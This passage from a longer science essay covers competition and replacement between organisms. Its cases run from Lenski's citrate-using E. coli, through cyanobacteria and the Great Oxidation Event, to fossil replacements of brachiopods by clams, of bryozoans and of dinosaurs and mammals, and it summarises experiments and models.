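According to Turner and colleagues, the population had probably adapted to feed on acetate, which altered its metabolism so that access to citrate became slightly helpful instead of harmful. Mutations with large benefits had probably also become rarer as the population adapted, so a lineage with a tiny advantage was less likely to lose to a rival with a bigger one. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) similarly concludes that the lineage had to keep its potential to adapt until the competition subsided. In the early years, when large improvements were common, a lineage with a 1% advantage would probably have died out.

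Other microbiologists dispute that the ability is inherently rare. They argue that the long wait resulted from the experiment's conditions, and that *E. coli* should evolve citrate use fairly easily under direct selection for it. The 60-hour delay somewhat supports this, because the weak first version would have had time to start growing in a flask left undisturbed for a week. Under Lenski's timetable, however, the other eleven populations still had not evolved the ability after 75,000 generations.

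### What happened to the cells that could not use citrate

The citrate users dominated the flask, but their share of the cells exaggerates how much they took from the residents. The population reached about 200 million cells per millilitre with citrate use, compared with about 50 million for the original strain without it. Even if the number of residents had stayed the same, their share would have fallen to a quarter, because the newcomers were living on previously unused food.

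The citrate users also ate glucose, and they eliminated most of the other lineages. The one that survived had separated from the citrate users' ancestors more than 10,000 generations before the ability to use citrate appeared. Its cells started growing sooner after each transfer, so they had the glucose to themselves for a while. They also began to eat the citrate users' waste. The transporter that brings citrate into the cell releases one molecule of succinate, fumarate or malate for each molecule of citrate it takes in. Surviving non-users from generation 33,000 could not grow on these substances, but those from generation 34,000 could.

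Turner and colleagues measured how much this helped by growing non-users from generation 34,000 in competition with non-users from generation 33,000. In those thousand generations, the non-users had come to depend on the citrate users. The later cells had a relative fitness of 1.14 with citrate users in the flask but only 0.94 without them, because the later cells had become worse at growing on glucose.

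The citrate users also evolved to eat the waste, so the two groups competed for it as well as for glucose. The non-users died out after the groups had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations, or over four years of daily transfers. For most of that time, the coexistence would have looked stable.

### Getting in and doing harm

The citrate users had a new food, and their growing population eventually competed with the residents for the old one. To separate the two effects, *Niche and fitness differences determine invasion success and impact* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2018) measured niche overlap and relative fitness for many pairs of bacteria.

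They used eight species from a pond in Atlanta as residents and three other species as invaders. For each of the 24 pairs, they measured how fast each species multiplied alone and how fast it multiplied when they added a few of its cells to an established population of the other. The proportion by which the competitor slows its growth is the species' sensitivity, S. If S₁ is the invader's sensitivity and S₂ the resident's, then

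ρ = √(S₁S₂) and κ = √(S₂/S₁).

For example, if the resident slows the invader's growth by 40% and the invader slows the resident's by 90%, then ρ is 0.6 and κ is 1.5. The coexistence condition allows κ up to 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so the two should just be able to coexist.

In the main experiment, the researchers grew the residents alone and in all 28 possible pairs for two days, added about 10,000 cells of one invader and waited two more days. They tested each invader 108 times. *Serratia marcescens* established itself every time, *Bacillus cereus* 94 times and *Staphylococcus pasteuri* 37 times.

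Invaders were more likely to establish themselves where their niches differed more from the residents'. Niche difference predicted establishment slightly better than any other single factor, scoring 194 against 199 for fitness difference on a standard measure for comparing statistical models, where lower is better. It had a clearer lead in predicting how numerous the invaders became (1,850 against 1,886). Fitness difference was the better predictor of the invaders' effect on the residents' numbers (1,622 against 1,655). Once the analysis accounted for fitness, invaders with more distinct niches changed the residents' numbers less, as the theory predicts.

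How closely the species were related was a poor guide to niche overlap and did not reliably predict success or harm. Charles Darwin had suggested relatedness as another predictor, expecting invaders to do worse among close relatives because relatives tend to need the same things.

A newcomer can therefore succeed without endangering the residents if it does so by using something they do not. But after only two days, a resident that was still present may have been dying out. The predictors also came from growth trials with the same species in the same liquid, so they were not entirely independent of the outcome. Li and colleagues point out in their defence that growth rate and final abundance were unrelated when the species grew alone, but with only eleven species they could have missed a moderate relationship.

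In *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability*, Barber, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) gave competitors much longer to evolve. They grew baker's yeast with *Lactobacillus plantarum*, a bacterium from sourdough. Within ten days the mixture settled at about 48% bacteria on average, whether it began with 99 bacteria for every yeast cell or the reverse. They then kept 96 mixed cultures going for 925 generations, and both species survived in 95 of them.

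They also let each species evolve alone. Without yeast, the *Lactobacillus* populations grew from about 400,000 cells per millilitre to 200 million within 200 generations. The researchers then put three of these strains back with yeast. Two usually died out, surviving 50 generations in only eight and four of 28 cultures. The third survived but became less numerous. Strains that had evolved alongside yeast continued to coexist with it. Adapting to life alone had made the bacteria worse at living with yeast, so a strain's growth by itself poorly predicted how it would do with a competitor.

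Across the pairings, fitness differences explained 48% of the variation in coexistence, and niche differences explained 8.5%. Barber and colleagues measured coexistence by how fast the weaker species grew when rare, which is close to what Li and colleagues meant by establishment, yet here fitness mattered more. One likely reason is that every pairing involved the same two species. The original strains already had quite separate niches, since each grew as well in liquid the other had used as in fresh liquid. If niches vary little from pair to pair, they cannot explain much of the variation in outcomes, however important they are. The two studies also measured fitness differently. Li and colleagues compared how strongly each species slowed the other, whereas Barber and colleagues compared how dense each became alone.

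### What is missing from a flask

Laboratory conditions are unusually constant. Lenski's populations live at 37°C and get the same food at the same time every day. The S type depends on the hours of starvation before each transfer, so a different feeding schedule might remove its niche.

The communities also contain very few species. Li and colleagues never used more than two resident species, and they warn that their results may not hold in communities with more. Many other bacteria can grow on citrate when oxygen is present. In a pond, some of them would probably have been eating it already, so the first *E. coli* to use citrate, which used it poorly, would have had competitors from the start.

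No genes can enter Lenski's flasks from outside, so a population has only the abilities that its own mutations produce. Outside the laboratory, researchers have found many *E. coli* that grow on citrate, including some from pigeons, pigs, cattle and horses. According to Blount, all of these carried the citrate transporter gene on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and the gene was foreign to *E. coli*.

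## Oxygen-producing bacteria in the geological record

The citrate users in Lenski's laboratory gained a food that nothing else in their flask could use. The ancestors of cyanobacteria gained a similar advantage in the early ocean when they began to take electrons from water. Researchers cannot revive these ancestors and test them against their rivals, so the evidence comes from old rocks, the genes of living bacteria and models of the ocean's chemistry.

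### Electrons from water

Photosynthesis uses light to build sugar from carbon dioxide, and each carbon atom needs four electrons. A dissolved iron atom gives up only one, so the older iron-using bacteria need four iron atoms for every carbon atom, and when the local iron runs out they have to wait for more to arrive. Cyanobacteria use water instead:

CO₂ + H₂O → CH₂O + O₂,

where CH₂O stands for a unit of sugar. An ocean cell cannot run out of water. Today this reaction produces more than 99% of the organic carbon that living things make each year, according to Ward and Shih (2021), in *Granick revisited*.

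Cyanobacteria also had no rival that could split water for photosynthesis. Watson points out in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025) that this ability evolved only once. It needs two light-driven systems working together and a unique catalyst, and no other bacteria have the combination.

If using water had given cyanobacteria even a 1% advantage throughout the ocean, they should have gone from very rare to dominant within a few years, assuming they divided once a day. Currents would have needed longer to carry them around the world, but far less than millions of years. So if there was a long delay before oxygen built up, either cyanobacteria had no advantage in most of the ocean, or they took over early and something else used up their oxygen. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because the rocks mostly record oxygen, not the number of cyanobacteria.

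### How geologists date the rise of oxygen

Several kinds of rock changed at roughly the same time, and Olejarz and colleagues list the main ones. Before the Great Oxidation Event, rivers deposited grains of pyrite and uraninite, which oxygen destroys. Thick beds of iron-rich sediment formed in the sea, which required dissolved iron to travel through the water. Afterwards, the grains disappeared from river sandstones and the iron beds became uncommon. Rust-coloured sediments appeared on land, and soils began to keep their iron instead of losing it to rainwater.

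Geologists still disagreed in the 1990s about when oxygen rose. Sulphur isotopes largely settled the question (Kasting and Ji 2025, *Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth*). Sulphur has four stable isotopes, which differ in mass. Most processes sort them by mass, so the shift in one isotope can be used to predict the shift in another. This prediction often fails in rocks from before the rise in oxygen. Experiments show that ultraviolet light produces this odd pattern when it breaks up sulphur dioxide gas. But when oxygen exceeds about a hundred-thousandth of today's level, nearly all the sulphur dioxide from volcanoes turns into sulphate, mixing the products together and erasing the pattern. Models still cannot reproduce the size of the old signal, so its exact cause is uncertain, but it disappears when the other evidence suggests it should.

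The sulphur signal is a sensitive test for the first traces of oxygen, but it provides little information about what happened next. *A nutrient control on oxygenation dynamics during Earth's Great Oxidation Episode* (Alcott, Mills and colleagues, 2026) dates the whole transition to between 2.43 and 2.06 billion years ago, a span of 370 million years. The signal seems to vanish and return more than once, and the paper places permanent oxygenation of the atmosphere only about 2.22 billion years ago. Other researchers place it at 2.32 billion. *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans* explains that the later reappearances could come from sulphur that eroded out of older rocks into younger sediments.

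Oxygen may also have overshot, rising to between 1% and 40% of today's level and then collapsing, according to *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event*. Even the older view, that the event was a single one-way change, held that it took 1 to 10 million years, according to *Onset of persistent surface ocean oxygenation during the Great Oxidation Event*.

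### The disputed start

Estimates of when bacteria began to split water differ by more than a billion years. The earliest estimates come mainly from molecular clocks, a method that compares related genes in living organisms to estimate how long ago they diverged. *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation* (Horne, Goldblatt and Kump, 2025) cites one such estimate that puts the water-splitting machinery at more than 3.5 billion years old.

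Fossils give little support to such an early date. Cyanobacteria build many of today's stromatolites, which are layered mounds. Stromatolites also occur in rocks 3.5 billion years old, but *Dating the Bacterial Tree of Life Based on Ancient Symbiosis* notes that these could have formed without oxygen-producing bacteria, and perhaps without life. The paper's molecular clock analysis dates the first oxygen-producing cyanobacteria to between 3.0 and 2.5 billion years ago.

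Kasting and Ji also favour a date in this range. They accept chromium and molybdenum isotopes as signs of some oxygen production 3.0 billion years ago, and think it became significant about 2.7 billion years ago. Organic carbon from that time contains too little of the heavier isotope carbon-13 for any single way of fixing carbon to explain. One explanation is that microbes released the carbon as methane and other bacteria then ate the methane, with each step reducing the share of carbon-13. The methane-eating bacteria would have needed oxygen. Nitrogen and sulphur isotopes change at about the same time.

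Oxygen could have been present locally while the atmosphere had almost none. Kasting and Ji describe "oxygen oases", microbial mats and patches of surface ocean where cyanobacteria thrived. They estimate that oxygen escaping into the air survived for only about four hours before it reacted, so it would have formed plumes that faded downwind, much as pollution does.

In *Timing the Evolutionary Advent of Cyanobacteria and the Later Great Oxidation Event*, Garcia-Pichel, Lombard and colleagues (2019) found genetic evidence of a large gap between the first cyanobacteria and the Great Oxidation Event. Some cyanobacteria make a sunscreen called scytonemin, which blocks a kind of ultraviolet light that does damage only when oxygen is present. Scytonemin mainly protects dormant cells, which produce no oxygen, so it would have been useful only once the surroundings stayed oxygenated. The researchers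 dated the gene duplications behind the sunscreen to get a minimum age for the event that did not depend on rock chemistry.

Trost, Gennis and colleagues (2025), in *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event*, reject the gap and argue that water-splitting evolved only shortly before the atmosphere changed, which they acknowledge is a minority view. Much of the evidence for earlier oxygen has been refuted or disputed. Supposed chemical traces of cyanobacteria in rocks 2.7 billion years old turned out to be contamination, as Kasting and Ji agree, and supposed cyanobacterial fossils 3.5 billion years old were mineral structures from hot vents. Some rocks with signs of early "whiffs" of oxygen may have oxidised long after they formed, although the original researchers dispute this. Trost and colleagues also distrust molecular clocks, because bacteria often pass genes to unrelated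 bacteria, which can make a gene look much older than it is.

Trost and colleagues' own evidence concerns the enzymes that cells use to breathe oxygen. They took a family tree that other researchers had dated and marked the living bacteria that have these enzymes. One family of enzymes occurs in 41 separate branches, and only one of those branches is older than the Great Oxidation Event. This fits a late start, but fits an early one with oases almost as well, since bacteria far from an oasis would have had no use for such an enzyme. They also assumed from the outset that the enzymes could not be older than the event, and attributed the exception to a later gene transfer.

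A date around 2.7 billion years ago seems best supported for now. The isotope ratios of three elements change at that time, and a sceptic has to explain each change. But sceptics have been right about several earlier claims, so a later start remains possible.

The lesson of this case depends heavily on when cyanobacteria began splitting water. If they were doing so 3.5 billion years ago, the ability existed for more than a billion years before it changed the atmosphere, which is longer than animals have existed. If they started 2.7 billion years ago, there were still nearly 300 million years in which the ability was not enough. If the ability evolved just before the atmosphere changed, the hard part was evolving it, and the rest followed quickly. Trost and colleagues cite a simple model in which the new oxygen takes about 100,000 years to overwhelm everything that could absorb it.

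### Rivals that took the phosphorus first

If cyanobacteria evolved at an early or middle date, the delay before oxygen built up needs an explanation. Ozaki and colleagues propose that iron-using bacteria kept cyanobacteria short of phosphorus, which both needed. The iron users would have lived in dimmer water below the cyanobacteria, as older kinds of photosynthetic bacteria do in some lakes today, and would have been first to reach the phosphorus rising from the deep ocean.

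To test whether iron-using bacteria can compete for scarce phosphorus, researchers grew a modern strain from Kabuno Bay in East Africa for 88 hours. It kept growing after dissolved phosphate had fallen below 4 billionths of a mole per litre, apparently by taking phosphate from rust particles. Its genome contains the kind of high-affinity uptake system that marine cyanobacteria use when phosphorus is scarce.

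They then modelled the competition in the ocean, where the result depends on the ratio of dissolved iron to phosphorus in deep water. The model's photosynthesisers need one phosphorus atom for every 106 carbon atoms. Iron users also need four iron atoms per carbon atom, or 424 for each phosphorus atom. Below a ratio of about 424, iron users should therefore run out of iron first and leave some phosphorus for cyanobacteria, while above it they should use up all the phosphorus. In the full model, iron users strongly suppress cyanobacteria as the ratio approaches about 400, and oxygen rises in a runaway process when the ratio is below about 20.

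Ozaki and colleagues estimate that the ratio was between 700 and 2,000 before the Great Oxidation Event, and about a tenth of that for much of the time afterwards. If these figures are right, cyanobacteria could hardly have grown in the open ocean at first, even with abundant water. The estimates are rough because they rely on indirect evidence for both iron and phosphorus.

Another weakness is the assumption that ancient iron users were as good at living in dim light as modern ones. Ozaki and colleagues defend it on the grounds that the light-harvesting machinery involved seems to be very old in this group of bacteria. Ward and Shih suggest instead that the older photosynthesisers originally lived in bright surface water and used ordinary chlorophyll. They propose that these bacteria widely adopted bacteriochlorophyll, a pigment that absorbs the light cyanobacteria leave behind, only after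 cyanobacteria had pushed them into deeper, dimmer places. If so, the dim-light advantage was partly a result of the takeover and could not have delayed it. This history is also a hypothesis, because the oldest branches of Ward and Shih's gene trees are uncertain.

### Why an earlier start could mean a longer delay

Cyanobacteria may instead have been productive for a long time while reactions with volcanic gases, dissolved iron and methane removed their oxygen. Microbes produce methane when they break down dead cells, so more photosynthesis also meant more methane.

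Horne and colleagues studied this possibility with a model of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and phosphorus in the air, ocean and crust. In the model, the atmosphere switches to its oxygen-rich state when

N / √(r − ΔC) > 6 × 10⁸.

Here N is the amount of organic matter that photosynthesis produces, r is the supply of oxygen-consuming material from the Earth's interior, and ΔC is the net build-up of organic carbon in the crust. All three are measured in equivalent moles of oxygen per year. Doubling N changes this ratio as much as cutting r − ΔC to a quarter of its value.

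At the threshold, there is enough oxygen for an ozone layer to begin forming. Ozone blocks the ultraviolet light that drives the reactions between oxygen and methane, so each oxygen molecule lasts longer and more ozone can form. During the transition, the average lifetime of oxygen in the air increases about a thousandfold.

The model runs started water-splitting at different times between 3.75 and 2.5 billion years ago. When it started before about 3 billion years ago, oxygen rose only after a long delay, and the earliest starts led to the latest rises. When it started later than that, the atmosphere became rich in oxygen almost at once.

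The cause was a shortage of phosphorus, which in the model reaches the sea mainly from the weathering of continents, and these were small at first. If water-splitting begins while phosphorus is scarce, production rises, but not enough to cross the threshold. Dead cells sink into deep water, where bacteria recycle them less completely because there is no oxygen, so more phosphorus is buried. Some of it becomes part of the continents in organic form, and in the model only weathering by oxygen-rich air can release it again. As this continues, the early cyanobacteria lock away more and more of the phosphorus they need to change the atmosphere.

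A later start avoids the trap because phosphorus has had time to accumulate. Oxygen rises almost immediately if the amount of phosphorus at the Earth's surface is already above about 20% of today's, as it is in the standard run from around 3.25 billion years ago. A shortage of nitrogen can also shorten the delay. If bacteria evolve the ability to take nitrogen from the air only after water-splitting has begun, the shortage keeps production low and phosphorus builds up. If they never evolve it, the model's atmosphere stays almost free of oxygen until fungi colonise the land 750 million years ago.

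This result makes the date of around 2.7 billion years ago harder to explain, because the standard run would then put the Great Oxidation Event about 300 million years too early. Slower growth in the phosphorus supply would delay the tipping point and could reconcile the model with that date, but nobody knows that growth rate well. Some geochemists think the late Archean ocean had at least as much phosphate as the modern one. The model also leaves out phosphorus from hot vents and seafloor weathering, and Horne and colleagues expect that adding these sources would lower the 20% figure.

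In this account, other microbes need not have been outcompeting cyanobacteria. In the model, far more organic matter sinks into the deep ocean once water-splitting photosynthesis begins, even though the atmosphere hardly changes for a billion years. Cyanobacteria could therefore have taken over the sunlit ocean long before the Great Oxidation Event. If so, the event marks when a chemical sink for oxygen filled up.

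### A small change in iron tips the balance

Olejarz and colleagues model the competition between iron users and cyanobacteria. In their model, y₁ is the dissolved iron in the water and y₂ is the phosphate. Both kinds of bacteria die at a rate of 1, in the model's units. Iron users multiply at a rate of y₁y₂, because they need both substances, and cyanobacteria at a rate of cy₂, because they need only phosphate. The ocean receives iron at rate f₁ and phosphate at rate f₂.

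Suppose that only iron users are present. Their numbers are steady when births equal deaths, so y₁y₂ = 1. They use iron and phosphate in equal amounts, and the model removes both from the water at the same background rate, so the difference between what remains equals the difference in supply: y₁ − y₂ = f₁ − f₂. A few cyanobacteria can increase only if cy₂ is greater than 1, which means that the iron users must leave more than 1/c of phosphate. At exactly that point y₂ = 1/c and y₁ = c. The iron users therefore resist invasion as long as

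f₁ − f₂ > c − 1/c,

which is the same as (c + 1)(c − 1)/c.

With f₂ = 80 and c = 10, the right-hand side is 9.9, so cyanobacteria can invade once the iron supply falls below 89.9. If they grew twice as fast, with c = 20, they could invade below 99.95. Doubling their growth rate has the same effect as cutting the iron supply by about 10%. Even someone who knew everything about the bacteria could not have predicted when they would take over without also knowing about the iron supply.

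Once cyanobacteria are common, their oxygen reacts with the dissolved iron and turns it to rust, which starves the iron users. How well this works depends on two more numbers. One is a, the oxygen that cyanobacteria release for each unit of phosphate they use. The other is b, the rate at which everything except iron removes oxygen. An ocean full of cyanobacteria keeps iron users out if

a(cf₂ − 1) > (b + c)(f₁ − c).

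Olejarz and colleagues use a = 10 and compare b = 100 with b = 80, which gives the following limits.

| | b = 100 | b = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria can invade when iron supply is below | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| Iron users can return when iron supply is above | 82.6 | 98.8 |
| Outcome between the two limits | Both coexist | Whichever is established stays |

At b = 100, other chemicals remove much of the oxygen before it can rust the iron. As the iron supply drops below 89.9, cyanobacteria increase gradually and iron users decline. At an iron supply of 86, the equations put cyanobacteria at 54% of their eventual numbers and iron users at 46% of their former numbers. The iron users disappear from the main ocean at 82.6. If the iron supply rises again, the process reverses.

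At b = 80, more of the oxygen is left to react with iron. The iron users stay dominant until the iron supply falls below 89.9, although an ocean dominated by cyanobacteria is already stable by then. Below that level, cyanobacteria replace them completely, with no stable mixture in between. Raising the supply back to 90 or 95 does not restore the iron users, which can return only above 98.8. This is a priority effect, maintained by the cyanobacteria's own waste.

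The dividing line between the two cases is b = c(a − 1), or 90 with these values. At c = 20 it rises to 180, so the change is sudden even at b = 100, and the iron users could return only if the iron supply rose above 153. Faster growth therefore matters more for keeping the ocean than for entering it.

Neither a nor b appears in the condition for invasion. While cyanobacteria are scarce, they make so little oxygen that its rate of removal hardly matters. Many explanations of the Great Oxidation Event rely on weaker chemical sinks for oxygen, which means a lower b in this model, but this change can start the takeover only if enough cyanobacteria keep drifting in from lakes and other refuges. A fall in iron or a rise in phosphate can start it without that influx, and geologists expect both as a planet's interior cools and its continents emerge from the sea.

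Olejarz and colleagues chose their values to illustrate the two kinds of change rather than from measurements, so we can't use their model to determine which kind occurred. The sulphur record might show which it was, because if oxygen came and went for 200 million years, the first rise was reversible. Alcott and colleagues used a South African drill core to identify a possible mechanism for these swings. In their account, melting glaciers washed phosphorus into the sea, photosynthesis increased and oxygen rose. Oxygen then released sulphate from rocks on land, and bacteria turned the sulphate into sulphide, which freed more phosphorus from the seabed. When the sulphate ran low, iron minerals trapped phosphorus again and oxygen fell. However, the sulphur signal responds to tiny amounts of oxygen, so cyanobacteria could have dominated the surface ocean throughout these swings.

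### How many anaerobes died

Popular accounts often describe the rise of oxygen as a catastrophe for anaerobes, organisms that live without oxygen. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* calls the resulting extinction one of the most disastrous biological events in the planet's history. It also shows oxygen rising to about today's level, well above most other estimates for the period.

*Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* says that evidence of mass extinction among microbes at the time "remains scant", but considers mass deaths a reasonable inference from the toxicity of oxygen. The chemistry behind that inference is sound. Trost and colleagues explain that oxygen picks up stray electrons inside cells and becomes superoxide, a highly reactive molecule. Oxygen also disables many enzymes that contain clusters of iron and sulphur. A cell without defences could easily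 have died in newly oxygenated water.

Living communities give some indirect support. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* examined a modern spring and found far more kinds of microbes in the parts without oxygen than in the water exposed to it. This suggests that oxygen can make a habitat unsuitable for many lineages, but not that those lineages die out everywhere.

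Anaerobes also remained in most of the ocean, because the deep sea had no oxygen until roughly 600 million years ago. Until then, the air also contained far less oxygen than it does now. Trost and colleagues think that cyanobacteria themselves limited the oxygen level. The enzyme they use to take nitrogen from the air stops working when the air is about 2% oxygen, compared with 21% today, so their growth would have slowed whenever oxygen approached 2%.

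Many existing microbes also had time to adapt. The genes for breathing oxygen passed repeatedly between unrelated bacteria, and Trost and colleagues infer more than 120 transfers for each of the two main enzyme families. Large numbers of cells probably died in surface waters, but a mass extinction of species remains a guess, because bacteria leave so few recognisable fossils that one could have happened without a trace.

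### Survivors and chloroplasts

According to Ward and Shih, the older kinds of photosynthesis also survive outside layered lakes, in the lower levels of microbial mats, in hot springs and in volcanically heated soils. Darkness, heat or sulphide keeps cyanobacteria out of these places or lets the older kinds compete. Most of the bacteria living there belong to groups that seem to have diversified after oxygen rose, using pigments and genes that they acquired from one another. The lineages that once fed the early ocean may be extinct, even though their way of life survived the takeover.

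Cyanobacteria may have gained their ability to produce oxygen through a similar exchange. Ward and Shih propose that one of the bacteria's two light-driven systems came from another lineage, now extinct or still undiscovered, and that combining the two systems made it possible to split water.

The ability later spread by a much closer kind of merger, when a single-celled organism with a nucleus engulfed a cyanobacterium that survived and eventually became a permanent part of the cell. *Dating the Origin and Spread of Plastids and Chromatophores* traces red algae, green algae, land plants and a small group called glaucophytes to this one event. The chloroplasts in a leaf descend from that cyanobacterium. Other cells then engulfed red and green algae, which spread the ability to many more groups, including some that have since become parasites.

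The host cells did not need to evolve water-splitting themselves, and as far as anyone knows none ever has. They had not been living by photosynthesis, so they were not among the organisms that cyanobacteria had displaced. Cyanobacteria still live on their own throughout the sunlit ocean, but on land most of the oxygen now comes from their descendants inside plants. In a second, independent merger, the ancestor of the photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, a genus of single-celled organisms, took in a different cyanobacterium.

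## Replacements of one group by another in the fossil record

Animals with shells or bones leave a much better record than bacteria, so palaeontologists can count how many kinds lived in each period and see which groups shrank as others grew. They once attributed most of these changes to competition, with a better-designed group gradually displacing an inferior one. The main alternative explanation is incumbency, a priority effect in which residents can hold their habitat for millions of years against newcomers that are just as good or better, until a catastrophe removes the residents.

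### How to look for competition in old rocks

The simplest way to study a replacement is to plot how many genera (groups of closely related species) or families each group had over time. If one group declines steadily while the other grows, the plot looks like two wedges pointing in opposite directions. Palaeontologists call this pattern a double wedge and have often taken it as a sign of competition. If the older group collapses in a mass extinction and the newer one expands only afterwards, the extinction probably made room for it.

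Michael Benton's *On the nonprevalence of competitive replacement in the evolution of tetrapods* (1996) applied a stricter test to amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. He sorted 840 families by where and how they lived, using the categories in the University of Bristol's *Fossil tetrapod families*. A new family could have displaced an older one by competition only if the two overlapped in time, place and way of life. He concluded that at most about a quarter of the families, and probably only half that many, could have displaced an older family this way when they originated. Even the lower figure may be too high, because two families can share a region and a diet without limiting each other. But the method can also miss competition between very different animals, such as a large and a small plant-eater.

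Diversity curves can also mislead because two groups may be responding differently to the same change in climate. Newer statistical models therefore estimate each group's origination rate (how often its genera give rise to new ones) and its extinction rate. They also allow for genera that left no known fossils. If two groups compete, a rise in the number of genera in one should lower the other's origination rate or raise its extinction rate.

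### Clams and brachiopods

Brachiopods have two shells and filter food from the water, as many clams do, but the two groups are not closely related. Brachiopods were among the main animals of the seabed until the mass extinction 252 million years ago, but bivalves, the group that includes clams and mussels, are far more diverse today. The naturalist Louis Agassiz took this change as evidence that clams were superior, and the two groups became the textbook example of one group gradually replacing another through competition.

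Gould and Calloway rejected the story in *Clams and brachiopods* (1980). They attributed the switch to a single event, the mass extinction, which devastated brachiopods and did relatively little harm to clams. Otherwise the diversity of the two groups tended to rise and fall together, which suggests that the same conditions were good or bad for both, as the Hooper Museum's *Faunal Effects* explains.

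*Ecological interactions on macroevolutionary time scales* (Liow, Reitan and Harnik 2015) reopened the question by comparing rates instead of totals. It found that changes in bivalve extinction helped to predict later changes in brachiopod origination, as you would expect if brachiopods benefited whenever bivalves did badly. But brachiopod extinction predicted brachiopod origination too, so a disaster that struck both groups could have produced the same link. *An unknown Phanerozoic driver of brachiopod extinction rates* (Reitan and Liow 2017) put several rates into one model and found the link again, along with others that competition can't easily explain, such as brachiopod origination raising bivalve origination.

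Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods*, used about 332,000 fossil records from 2,484 bivalve and 3,427 brachiopod genera. At the end-Permian mass extinction, the brachiopods' extinction rate was almost double that of the bivalves, and several major brachiopod groups disappeared. The surviving groups did not decline over the long term, and by the Middle to Late Jurassic, roughly 90 million years later, they were as diverse as they had been before the extinction.

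Guo and colleagues found that brachiopods produced fewer new genera when bivalves were diverse, as expected if the two groups competed, but so did bivalves. Both groups produced many new genera just after mass extinctions, when diversity was low, and the relationship disappeared in quieter periods. They also separated bivalves that live on the seabed, which need much the same food and space as brachiopods, from those that burrow into it. If competition were responsible, the surface-dwellers should have had the stronger effect, but the strong correlation was with the burrowers.

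Incumbency does not fit this case very well either. Bivalves were much more abundant than brachiopods right after the extinction, so they should have kept brachiopods out, yet brachiopods began to diversify again about 2 million years later. Heat may better explain the delay. The sea was exceptionally hot after the extinction, and brachiopods recovered mainly once it cooled, whereas bivalves diversified in the heat. Today's large difference in diversity comes mainly from the brachiopods' heavy losses in the mass extinction and from a much later expansion of bivalves that brachiopods did not match, for reasons that remain unclear.

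The animals do sometimes compete. In cage experiments, mussels increased the death rate of brachiopods, especially when predators were absent. But predators and other disturbances usually seem to stop this competition before one side eliminates the other, and chance largely determines which larva settles on a patch of seabed.

### Bryozoans that win their contests

Bryozoans are tiny animals that live in colonies, many of which encrust shells and rocks. When two colonies meet, one often grows over the other, and fossils can preserve the result. This makes bryozoans one of the few groups in which palaeontologists can observe an advantage separately from long-term success. Colonies of one group, the cheilostomes, routinely overgrow those of an older group, the cyclostomes.

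Lidgard, Di Martino and colleagues (2021), in *When fossil clades 'compete'*, compiled 40,190 fossil records from the past 150 million years. Cheilostomes began to outnumber cyclostomes in the average local collection of species about 85 to 75 million years ago, and in genera worldwide about 77 to 69 million years ago. They therefore seem to have moved ahead before the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, without a catastrophe first removing the cyclostomes. Cyclostomes nevertheless survived, and their worldwide diversity showed no sustained fall as cheilostomes kept diversifying.

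To find out whether one group's rates affected the other's, Lidgard and colleagues used equations of the form

dX₂ = −α(X₂ − μ₂ − β(X₁ − μ₁)) dt + σ dB.

X₁ might be the logarithm of the cheilostomes' origination rate and X₂ that of the cyclostomes'. Each μ is a long-run average, α is how fast X₂ returns to its usual level, and the last term adds random variation. If X₁ is one unit above its average, X₂ moves towards a level β units above its own average. A β of zero means X₁ has no influence on X₂. If new cheilostomes were suppressing new cyclostomes, β should be negative.

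The best-fitting models included no effect of cheilostome origination on cyclostome origination or extinction. The best-supported link was between the two groups' extinction rates. A model in which each rate affected the other had 3.9 times the support of a model with no link, which is moderate evidence. The estimated effect of cheilostome extinction on cyclostome extinction (β) was 0.52, so cyclostomes tended to die out when cheilostomes did, whereas competition predicts that cyclostomes would benefit. However, the plausible range for β ran from −0.35 to 1.21, so even its sign is uncertain. Changes in the two groups' local shares of species had no detectable relationship with any of the worldwide rates.

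*Competitive displacement among post-Paleozoic cyclostome and cheilostome bryozoans* (Sepkoski, McKinney and Lidgard, 2000), an earlier analysis of the diversity curves, reached a different conclusion. It used what is in effect the Lotka–Volterra model, with genera in place of individuals. With a mass extinction added at about the right time, the model reproduced the history of both groups. So competition can explain the curves, but the later study found little sign of it in the rates of origination and extinction. Neither study settles the matter, because nobody has counted overgrowth contests at enough fossil sites to compare them directly with those rates.

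Winning contests with other species may do little to make a species dominant. Liow, Di Martino and colleagues studied competition among cheilostome species in New Zealand over about 2 million years. Some species consistently won and others consistently lost, but competitive ability was unrelated to which species dominated. Colonies of the same species tended to grow close together, and most of their encounters ended in a stand-off. As in Haldane's example of the litters, an advantage over other species doesn't help a colony against neighbours of its own species. A poor competitor can also persist by reproducing quickly or settling where stronger colonies are absent.

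### Dinosaurs, then mammals

Dinosaurs came to dominate life on land about 30 million years after their first definite fossils. In *Digestive contents and food webs record the advent of dinosaur supremacy*, Qvarnström, Vikberg Wernström and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of this rise from more than 500 fossil droppings, vomits and gut contents, along with bite marks on bones. They compared five communities that lived at different times in what is now Poland.

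The evidence suggests that large plant-eating dinosaurs replaced older herbivores in Poland through a mixture of opportunity and advantage. Before the dinosaurs appeared there, the biggest herbivore was *Lisowicia*, a distant relative of mammals that seems to have fed mainly on conifers. Then the climate changed, and the vegetation with it. The dinosaurs ate a wider range of plants, including burnt ones. A broad diet would have been most useful when familiar plants were disappearing, so the change in climate may have determined when the advantage mattered. The Polish sequence covers only one region, though, and large plant-eating dinosaurs had reached neighbouring areas earlier.

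One of the same communities, from about 205 to 210 million years ago, also included a small early relative of mammals. Mammals and their close relatives then lived beside dinosaurs for roughly 140 million years. They evolved to swim, glide, burrow and climb, but most stayed smaller than a cat. The largest well-known species, *Repenomamus giganticus*, was about the size of a badger. A fossil of a smaller relative of this species has a young dinosaur in its stomach, so mammals sometimes won individual encounters with dinosaurs.

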